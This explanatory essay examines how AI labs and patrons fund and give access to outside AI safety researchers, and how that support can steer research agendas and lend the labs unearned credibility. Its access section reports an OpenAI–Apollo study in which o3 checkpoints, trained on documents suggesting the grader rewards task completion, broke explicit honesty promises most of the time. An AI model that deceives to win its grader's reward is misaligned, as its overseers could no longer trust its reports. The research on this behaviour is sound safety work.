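# Separating resource provision from agenda-setting influence in AI safety partnerships

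## What labs and patrons give to AI safety researchers

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence can cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Most of it now concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do a wide variety of tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable behaviour, or people losing control of a system) and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. A researcher might test whether a model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, test whether it breaks a promise when it would benefit from doing so, or examine the network's internals to find the computation that produced an answer.

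Much AI safety research depends on things owned by the companies it studies. The firms that train the most capable models ("labs" for short), among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of their best models on their own servers. Without the weights, an outsider can send the model a question and read the reply but can't examine its internal workings. Researchers often can't buy the model, or can buy only the finished version that the company sells.

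Universities are a long way from being able to build AI models that match industry's. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research institute Epoch AI found none from academia. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that universities also cannot get proprietary data and compute on comparable terms. In interviews for an older study, *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, some researchers said they had dropped whole research agendas because they could not get suitable models.

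In an AI safety partnership, the provider is the lab, company, foundation, government or individual that supplies a resource, and the recipient is the researcher or organisation that uses it. A patron is a wealthy individual who supports research, or a foundation that gets most of its money from such a person. In-kind support is any resource other than money, such as computing credits, free use of a model, data or staff time.

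### Money

Of the resources that labs and patrons give AI safety researchers, cash depends least on who provides it. A dollar buys the same things whichever funder it comes from, so a recipient who loses a grant can replace it if another funder is willing to pay.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists gifts to MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers. Its cash donations for 2025 total about $20.9 million, including $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and the smallest was $400. AI companies appear under a separate heading for non-cash gifts. OpenAI gave access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding agent Codex in March 2026, worth an estimated $120,000. Google gave an award for its Gemini models in November 2025 (about $100,000), Thinking Machines Lab gave research grants the same month with no stated value, and Anthropic gave about $35,000 of credits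 in late 2024. OpenAI's gift equals roughly 0.6% of MATS's 2025 cash donations, so MATS could presumably have bought the same subscriptions itself.

Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and builds tests for it, lists its donors separately from its clients. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, and the largest is $22.7 million of general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A second list covers collaborations and consultations. It includes the labs OpenAI (for developing the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and in 2026 for a data audit and other work on it), Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as government bodies such as the EU AI Office. This list gives the kind of work and the year but not the amounts, and Epoch AI may leave out engagements under $30,000. The distinction matters because general support leaves the recipient free to choose its projects,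 while a fee pays for specific work the client wanted.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from several foundations and from the AI Safety Fund, which an industry body backs, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, through a $36 million grant, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). A foundation can also be closely tied to a lab. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion within a year, Fortune (2026) reported, though much of that will go to health and life science.

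### Compute and credits

Gifts of computing power ("compute") come as access to chips or as API credits. A researcher with borrowed or rented chips can run any open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has released the weights for download. API credits are prepaid use of a company's own models over the internet and can be used only with that company.

Many organisations other than labs can supply compute. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers free use of 80 A100 GPUs, on the grounds that many researchers outside industry could not otherwise do advanced safety work. The nonprofit Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* provides grants, office space and compute in San Francisco and Berlin, with priority for projects that will use the space in person. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre to run a national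 AI research resource.

Companies that sell AI services give researchers credits to use them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models, spendable on the company's Tinker platform. OpenAI offers outside researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for models it already sells to the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, takes no money from AI companies but uses their free tokens (units of model use).

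Money can replace nearly all of this, since credits are a discount on something researchers could buy. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for a compute budget in July 2026, and a recipient with a grant like that can choose among providers. But companies cap how fast a customer may query a model, and a larger budget does not always raise the cap. Compute for very large experiments is also scarce, because safety research competes with capability research (work on making models more powerful) and with paying customers for the same machines. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats this scarcity as the central problem for a regulator. It cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of the compute it had then secured, over four years, on its own alignment research, a far larger commitment than a thousand dollars of credits.

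### Access to models

Ordinary access is what any paying customer gets. Privileged access is what a developer grants only to outsiders it has selected, and most of it can't be bought.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or lets the evaluator train the model further on custom data. White-box access covers everything, including the activations (the network's internal signals as it works) and the gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the result. Deeper access is not necessarily more privileged. Testing an unreleased model,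 or a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, can require only black-box access and still be impossible to buy, while some companies sell a degree of further training, a form of grey-box access, to ordinary customers.

Labs also give evaluators time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

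Privileged access made possible a joint study by OpenAI and the nonprofit Apollo Research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). It tested whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The researchers took checkpoints (copies saved at different moments of training) of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and another copy on documents implying that it rewards honesty. The late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time after training on the first set of documents and 9% after the second. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training. Customers cannot get partly trained versions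 of o3, but the paper also includes experiments on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, that anyone with enough hardware could try to repeat.

*Model access for third-parties* lists five causes of the gap in model access between insiders and outsiders: labs may never release a model, may release it months after their own staff start using it, may add safeguards that block legitimate research, may price or ration it out of reach, or may keep private the techniques that get the most out of it. A bigger grant directly solves only the price problem. The essay adds that in late June 2026, the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price. One reply distinguishes using a model to speed up research from studying the model itself. Studying a model depends much more on being able to train it further and see its internals.

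Anthropic's programme for outside researchers provides free credits but excludes non-public models. Governments aren't guaranteed access either. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

Most of these arrangements are revocable access: the provider may lawfully withdraw the models, compute or data at will.

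### Confidential information and staff time

Evaluators can interpret a model's answers better if they know how the company made and tested it. Charnock and colleagues group the useful facts under training data, deployment settings (such as the hidden instructions a product gives the model), the company's own test results, and its safety measures. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, an evaluator who has read the hidden instructions can better tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or was instructed to refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside assessors often lack the access they need to judge risk, and that public information can mislead them. Only the developer can supply most of these facts, and they have no market price.

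In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR used this access to produce its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Before publication, the companies approved which non-public facts the report could include.

People who receive secrets also have to work to protect them. METR (2026) sorts information about models, its relationships with labs, and its funding into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

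Staff time is easy to overlook because nobody bills for it. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, outside researchers spend four months on a project with an Anthropic mentor and about $15,000 a month for compute. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship in April, with a stipend, compute and mentors, but no access to internal systems. A grant can replace some of this staff time by paying for experienced researchers, including former lab employees, but it cannot hire an engineer who recently ran training at a lab and still works there.

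### Three questions inside one partnership

An announcement that a lab "supports" some researchers doesn't specify who provides the resources, who decides how the researchers use them, or whose reputation benefits from the result.

The party that supplies the resources can differ from the one that chooses the projects or the one that benefits. OpenAI supplied the subscriptions to MATS, but an entry in a donation list doesn't show who picks the projects. In the Anthropic fellowship, the company supplies nearly everything, mentor and fellow choose the project together, and the credit goes partly to the fellow and partly to Anthropic, which has used one fellow's method in its own safeguards. Epoch AI checks who will make the decisions by asking, before it takes on a partner, whether it will have full editorial independence, and it promises to reveal who supplies its resources by disclosing industry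 sponsorship and data agreements. Neither practice shows how much a lab gains from having Epoch AI's name next to its model's score.

One risk is agenda-setting influence, which is a provider's effect on which questions researchers study, who studies them and what methods they use, as distinct from its effect on the answers. The other is borrowed credibility, which is public trust that a provider gains from its association with independent researchers, beyond what their findings about it justify. Sometimes a separate body, called an intermediary, receives the provider's resources and decides who gets them.

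### An imaginary grant

Suppose a lab directly offers outside researchers $50,000 in credits and early access to an unreleased model to study deception. Petra, who runs a two-person group at a small university, wants to test whether the model behaves better when it believes someone is grading it. This example is hypothetical, but most of the steps have real counterparts, and the lab could intervene at every step.

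1. The lab writes the call. It picks the topics, the size of the award and the product the award pays for. OpenAI lists seven areas of interest for its credits, while welcoming proposals outside them. Petra words her proposal to match the list.

2. The lab chooses among the applicants. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* explains that reviewers consider whether a proposal fits the programme's objectives and research priorities, and whether the applicant is genuine. Petra gets in. Someone who wanted to study the lab's lobbying does not.

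3. The two sides sign terms. These cover when the credits expire, what Petra must keep secret, which uses of the model the lab forbids, and who may read the paper before it comes out. The lab has lawyers for this, and Petra has an afternoon.

4. The lab switches on the access. It decides which version of the model she gets, with or without safety filters, for how many weeks and at how many queries a minute. A week with the filtered version will produce a shallower study than a month with the unfiltered one, and nobody has to tell her what to conclude.

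5. Petra starts work, and a mentor from the lab suggests dropping an experiment. He may well be right. The lab can also suspend her account if her prompts look like misuse. OpenAI holds safety researchers to its ordinary usage policies and directs anyone who thinks a suspension was a mistake to an appeal through its help centre.

6. The credits run out. OpenAI does not top up an existing award, so a researcher who needs more must apply again and include details of progress. Under that rule Petra's lab would learn how the research was going just as it decided whether to keep paying for it.

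7. Petra sends the lab a draft. It can correct errors, ask for redactions, supply a fact that changes her interpretation, or sit on the draft while the model's release date goes by. What it can insist on depends on the terms from step 3. In METR's 2026 exercise the companies controlled the release of their non-public information and could leave without any public notice until they approved its use, but they had no right to approve the report itself.

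8. The paper comes out. The lab can promote it, cite it as evidence of outside scrutiny, or ignore it. It can also offer Petra a job: more than 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work at Anthropic full-time. If she stays at her university and wants to run the same test on the next model, she has to apply to the same lab again.

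## How a provider can shape a research agenda without changing any result

Suppose the lab in the imaginary grant never asks Petra to soften a finding, and she publishes everything she learns. The lab has still influenced the research agenda by helping to decide that someone would study deception in that model this year, that Petra would do it rather than another applicant, and that she would work by sending prompts, because the lab did not offer access to the network's internals.

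Biased results are a separate problem, in which a provider's interests slant the answer to a question that researchers did ask. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, while collaborations on the 2020 US election used a stricter rule that corrects for the number of outcomes tested. Under the stricter rule, a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform did not count as significant, though it would have passed the lenient threshold. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone set out to hide a harm. Fraud goes further than bias and involves inventing or altering data.

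Agenda-setting influence can distort the picture readers form from a body of research even when every paper in it is correct. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a common version called industrial distraction, in which a company funds sound research on other causes of the harm its product does. Tobacco companies promoted research into asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but people who hear mostly about asbestos will worry less about cigarettes. Coca-Cola similarly funded research into sedentary living and obesity.

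Choosing priorities is also an ordinary part of funding. A cancer charity pays for cancer research, and nobody complains that it neglects malaria. A lab may know better than outsiders which failures of its model deserve attention. Company money can also widen a researcher's options. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites work by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that industry-funded academics published more and could take up more novel topics. Influence over an agenda becomes worrying mainly when the provider has a stake in the answers and also supplies much of the field's resources. A lab could lose customers if someone showed that its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, so it has a reason not to support research on that question. If the lab is one funder among twenty, a researcher can take the question to another funder.

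### Where the influence enters

Researchers can see from a call for proposals which questions come with resources. Even when a call is open to other ideas, as OpenAI's is, an applicant with one free week will probably write the proposal that obviously fits. The form of the resource also narrows the topics. Thinking Machines Lab's credits make training experiments cheap but do little for a study of how schools use chatbots. Alcohol researchers have made similar complaints. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of their published views, includes one researcher's objection that the industry pays only for certain kinds of issue and leaves key policy questions alone. The review notes that this is an opinion from inside the field, not a measurement.

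Providers also influence the agenda by choosing which researchers to support, because researchers bring their own questions. A lab that wants more research on the internals of neural networks can support the groups already doing it instead of commissioning new work. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) expresses concern about the effect on careers, because a company that backs a named academic also raises that academic's standing. It proposes that companies fund organisations instead of named individuals, and that universities stop counting industry grants as a sign of good performance.

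Renewal lets the provider choose again with more information. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a cardiologist named Winkle, whom drug companies funded to study medicines that suppress irregular heartbeats. When Winkle identified a potential for deadly side effects and began much more rigorous investigations, the companies cancelled his contracts. They did not need to dispute his findings or pressure him, and they continued to fund other researchers.

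Access can shape what researchers study even when nobody intends it to. A researcher with API credits can study how a model answers a prompt, but not what months of conversation with it do to teenagers, because the company has those conversations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the developers hold: logs of real use, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to adjust the model, and internal test results. Questions that need those records go unstudied outside the company unless some of the material leaks.

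Finally, researchers guess which projects a funder will like. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare the technology industry with the tobacco industry. They reason that because most scientists need grants, and tobacco companies had made clear which questions they would not fund, applicants would have adjusted their questions to suit. This inference is plausible, but they don't support it with a count of changed proposals. Scientists also had a more direct reason for caution, because Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked with politicians to cut off government funding for Glantz, a scientist who opposed the industry. An AI lab can influence applicants without doing anything like this. For example, an Anthropic fellow who hopes for a job at the company can work out which project would make a good impression without being told.

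### A counterfactual test

One way to tell whether a provider has influenced an agenda is to ask whether anyone would have studied the question if the same resource had come without the provider choosing the topic. The lab changed Petra's topic if she had wanted to study emotional dependence on chatbots and switched to deception when she read the call, but not if she had planned her test for years and would have spent an unrestricted $50,000 on it.

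The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened if the money had come without conditions. So investigators usually ask the researchers. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies disagree on whether company ties skew academic agendas, and that these studies rely on interviews, surveys and case studies. People who answer a survey can overlook outside influences on their choice of topic, and they have some reason to prefer the answer that flatters them.

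The comparison can be hard to define. Only OpenAI has the half-trained copies of o3 that Apollo Research used, so there is no case of "the same resource without the provider's choice" to compare against unless OpenAI lets someone else allocate them. Unrestricted money isn't neutral either, since Petra's colleagues, her hopes of promotion and the fashions of her field would all influence what she studied. It would help a little if someone asked applicants, before they saw the call for proposals, what they would do with unrestricted money, or if labs published the topics of the proposals they rejected.

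A worse difficulty is that funding can shift the field's agenda even when every funded researcher passes the test. Suppose a lab supports ten people who would all have studied deception anyway. With that support, they run more experiments, publish more papers and train more students than the people the lab passed over.

### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner call this effect industrial selection. A funder shifts a field by supporting researchers whose existing topics or methods suit it, without changing anyone's conduct. Their main case is the heart drug research that Winkle worked on. In 1979 Lown, a professor at Harvard, proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats could prevent heart attacks, and warned that the drugs might sometimes make matters worse. His group judged a drug by whether patients lived, which took years to establish. Morganroth, and at first Winkle, judged it by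 whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such medicines.

During the early 1980s the quicker method became the default, even for researchers without company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies funded him, and many industry-funded researchers helped run the trial that exposed the danger.

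To answer the objection that the money must have biased these people unconsciously, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists whom money cannot sway. Each scientist compares no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time on average, with the drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. The simulation runs in rounds.

1. Each scientist runs trials of whichever option looks better so far, then updates that belief by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence), using its own data and its neighbours'. Before any funding, a scientist's capacity is between 50 and 100 trials a round.
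2. Scientists differ in method, so they see different success rates for the same option. One who counts regular heartbeats will see the drug succeed more often than one who counts survivors.
3. The company gives extra trials to every scientist whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.
4. Now and then a scientist leaves. The replacement copies the method of someone already there, and is more likely to copy a scientist who runs many trials.

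Even modest company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the chance further. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same method, because the company then gained nothing by choosing whom to fund. Holman and Bruner also added a public funder that supported the most productive scientists. This made the problem worse, since company money had helped make those scientists productive. The public funder helped only when it ignored company-funded trials. The usual protections for individuals, such as the freedom to publish, would not have helped, since nobody in the simulation suppressed anything.

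Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the simulated company knows each scientist's leanings in advance, which no real company could. In their version, with 100 scientists, the company has to learn by trial and error whose results it likes. It still pulled the community away from the truth, and did so more easily the more the scientists' methods varied. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. However, their model exaggerates the company's power in another way, because only funded scientists produce evidence, whereas Holman and Bruner's unfunded scientists keep working. When the company is the sole funder, it has therefore picked everyone whose results count.

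They also ask how a public funder could discount company-paid work when so many researchers fail to disclose such funding. Readers of research can partly protect themselves by consulting widely. In the simulations of *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), policy makers who heard from more scientists tended to form better beliefs, because a company then had to produce more evidence to mislead them. These simulations show that industrial selection requires no dishonesty, but they can't show how often it happens.

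### A worked example

A hypothetical field has 100 researchers, half working on topic A and half on topic B, who each write one paper a round. A provider that favors topic A funds everyone working on it, which raises their output by 50%. The field then produces 75 papers on A and 50 on B, so 60% of the papers are on A. A new generation of 100 researchers replaces the old one and chooses topics in proportion to the papers it sees, so 60 of them choose A. With the same funding, those 60 write 90 papers while the other 40 write 40, and A's share rises to 69%.

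In general, if p is A's share of researchers and s is the boost from funding, the share in the next round is

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

A's new share is its output, p(1 + s), divided by the whole field's output, which is p(1 + s) from A plus 1 − p from B. With s = 0.5, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. If A starts at 50%, its share rises to 60, 69, 77, 84 and 88% over five rounds. The ratio is then about 7.6 to 1, even though everyone has done honest work on a topic they chose freely.

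The result depends on some strong assumptions. The provider funds everybody on A and nobody on B, there is no other funder, the whole field turns over each round, and newcomers care only about the volume of papers. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption on its own.

| Change to the example | A's share after five rounds |
|---|---|
| No change | 88% |
| The provider reaches only half of the researchers on A | 75% |
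| Only a fifth of the field turns over each round | 60% |
| Half of the newcomers ignore output and split evenly between A and B | 59% |
| A public funder gives everyone an extra half a paper a round | 81% |
| A public funder gives that extra support only to the most productive, who all work on A | 97% |
| A public funder gives that extra support only to B | 50% |

Slow turnover only delays the shift, and A's share would keep rising past 60% in later rounds. If some newcomers choose independently, A's share levels off at about 59%. The assumption that they don't is probably the most doubtful one in the example, because real students also look for neglected questions where an early result will stand out. If many do, B recovers. Without such students, A would stay at 88% indefinitely even if the funding ended after round five, since nothing else in the formula favours B.

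A topic's share of researchers can also fall while their number grows. If the provider's money made the whole field larger, B could lose share and keep its researchers, though a field of 100 would have to grow to about 430 before 12% of it came to 50 people. The formula also doesn't measure whether A deserves the attention. If A is the more important topic, the provider has helped the field.

### Drug trials and soft drinks

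Medicine has the longest record of research on sponsorship, most of it about results. In 2017 Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of other studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored studies did.

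Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). The choice of question may partly explain the sponsored studies' favourable results. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same one. A company can run such a trial flawlessly and never learn whether a rival's drug works better. In such a trial the agenda produces the favourable result, and a reviewer who checks only the methods will find nothing wrong. Another, innocent explanation is that companies try to avoid paying for trials of drugs they expect to fail.

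A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Heavily cited trials are an unusual sample, because successful trials tend to be cited more.

Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on industry's influence on research agendas, and the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises their review. Nineteen of the articles compared topics by sponsor and showed that companies favoured products and processes they could sell. Food companies, for instance, tended to study single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than whole diets. Seven articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries.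 These are the most telling because they show motive, which counts of topics can't. The companies planned research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. The other ten articles reported researchers' views. Opinions on industry's proper role tended to depend on whether the researcher took its money, which is another reason to be wary of self-reports.

Fabbri's group also examined projects that food companies sponsored. About 40% concerned physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to the chocolate maker Mars had published enough detail for the analysis. The figures fit well with the idea that companies fund research that draws attention away from their products, but measuring a skew would also require knowing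 how often other funders pay for research on exercise.

### Social media research

Scientists who study social media depend on the platforms for data and for experiments on real users, much as AI safety researchers depend on labs. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, had collaborated with those companies' employees, or had worked there. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the three to five years that the journal's own rules cover.

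The researchers found disclosable ties for 49% of the articles. Only 20% indicated any link to industry in the authors' affiliations, the competing-interest statement or the acknowledgements. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. The true figures are probably higher, because when the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, public records had captured only 14% of the years in which those editors had company funding.

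A small share of authors accounts for most of these ties. Only 21% of authors had any tie, compared with 49% of articles, partly because one tied author is enough for a paper to count. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also added up each author's years of funding or collaboration, counting each company separately, and found that the top 10% of authors held 79% of the total. One author had 33 company-years. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie.

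Many of the people who judge the research also have industry ties. Of 80 academic editors, 34% had one, and none of the published articles disclosed these ties. The study estimates that about 80% of the articles had a tie somewhere in their writing or evaluation, once anonymous reviewers are included. This figure is less certain than the others because it relies on 82 reviewers who let the journals name them. Articles with industry ties also drew about twice as much attention as the others, counting academic citations, news stories, policy documents and social media.

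To check whether industry ties were more common in some topics, the researchers sorted the articles into five groups by the references they shared. Three groups (mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis) had ties at about the overall rate. Work on misinformation sharing had more, and it leaned towards experiments on why individual users pass on false headlines. Work on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harms from the platforms' own design, had few. The misinformation group contained nearly twice as many articles as the platform dynamics group, although each article drew half as many academic citations on average.

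Industrial distraction would produce this pattern, but other processes could too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that their correlational study can't show whether company money changed what scientists wanted to study or went to scientists who already preferred those topics. The study also can't show whether ties make people prominent or prominent people attract ties. Some of the skew might come from practical needs, if researchers who model networks mathematically have less use for a company's help than those who run experiments. A shortage of industry-linked studies on platform design also isn't evidence of what more such studies would have found.

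The researchers' own declaration of interests shows how hard it is to avoid ties to these companies. West had a formal role on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received no money from it. The university centre he and a co-author belong to has accepted funding and cloud credits from Microsoft.

### AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers AI as a whole, using about 49,800 papers connected with ten leading conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The study identified funders mainly from acknowledgements, so it will have missed any company support that researchers didn't mention. Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. If newcomers follow what gets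 cited, that gap could drive industrial selection. But better-known researchers may attract both funding and citations, and the correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation.

The evidence that company money narrows AI research is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Industry-funded papers cite one another slightly more than other papers cite them, but this tendency to cite within the group is even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones. Industry-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to ten leading fields, compared with 75% and 72% for the other two groups. This difference is small, and the ten fields are apparently the ones that industry-funded papers cite most, which would bias the comparison. The main analysis also stops in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

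*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* repeats a finding by Strauss and colleagues that, in safety research, companies concentrate on problems they can study before releasing a model, and that later problems such as bias are less likely to receive support. Strauss and colleagues counted publications and did not measure support. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and used an AI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies' most influential safety work was on alignment and testing. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from the universities.

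Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for subjects they consider high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These appeared in 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities', counting all such papers and not only those on safety. The gap is small overall but much wider for some subjects. The universities had 53 papers on misinformation and the companies had 8, although the universities published only a little over twice as many papers in total. But the keyword search was imprecise, and fewer than one in five of the papers it found under finance were about safety.

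Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a school of thought in AI safety focused mainly on human extinction. Even a funder with no product to sell could share that focus and push a field in the same direction. Strauss and colleagues also have their own perspective. They belong to an AI disclosure project that aims to get companies to open their deployment records to researchers, and three foundations funded their study.

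The study's main limitation is that it covers only what the labs' own staff publish. It doesn't show what outsiders do with a lab's credits or access, and a lab could in principle pay others to study what its own staff neglect. Detecting influence over recipients' agendas would require comparing the topics of supported researchers with those of similar researchers whom the labs turned down. Academics also wrote little about most of these subjects, as one would expect if the companies hold the records that such research needs. This suggests that funders' preferences are only part of the explanation.

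## Borrowed credibility

A lab that supports outside research can tell the public that independent scientists study its models. This may lead people to trust the lab more, which is justified if the scientists looked hard for faults and reported what they found. Borrowed credibility is any extra trust that the findings don't support.

Earned certification is the legitimate version of borrowed credibility. A carmaker deserves more trust after its car does well in a crash test, even if carmakers help pay for the test track. But the car must have had a real chance of failing, the carmaker must have been unable to hide a bad result, and buyers must know how the carmaker is connected to the testers. An AI lab could bias a test by giving outside testers only a version of the model that it had trained on similar tests, and it could hide a bad result through a contract that lets it veto publication.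 People who don't know about the relationship have no reason to check for either.

### How correct findings can produce undeserved trust

Suppose 100 labs each release a model, 50 of the models are safe, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Then 45 safe models and 15 unsafe ones pass. A reader who sees a pass should put the chance that the model is safe at 45 in 60, or 75%. Of the 40 models that fail, 5 are safe, so a fail should lower the chance to 12.5%. If every lab publishes its result, readers' trust averages 50% across the 100 models, which matches the share that are safe.

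Now suppose each lab can withhold a failing result without readers learning that the test took place. Readers give 75% to the 60 models that passed but leave the other 40 at their starting level of 50%, so average trust rises to 65%. Although every published result is correct, the labs as a group gain 15 points they didn't earn. Readers who knew about the tests could treat silence as a bad sign. So it matters whether a lab can quietly drop out of a study, as the companies in METR's 2026 exercise could until they approved the use of their information.

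A correct finding can also win trust on matters it didn't cover. If Petra shows that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is grading it, the lab deserves credit on that point. But if its chief executive mentions "our work with independent academics" in a speech, the lab may also get undeserved credit for its privacy practices. Even a critical paper can help the lab, since paying for criticism makes it look confident. And a lab can gain trust with no finding at all, from a university's logo on its website or its own name on a charity's list of donors.

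### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI models. After Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. It later explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved.

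More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and many did not know about OpenAI's involvement. Before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, Epoch AI asked OpenAI for permission to name it, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%, and featured the result in its marketing. Epoch AI then added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder recounts in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The footnote did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

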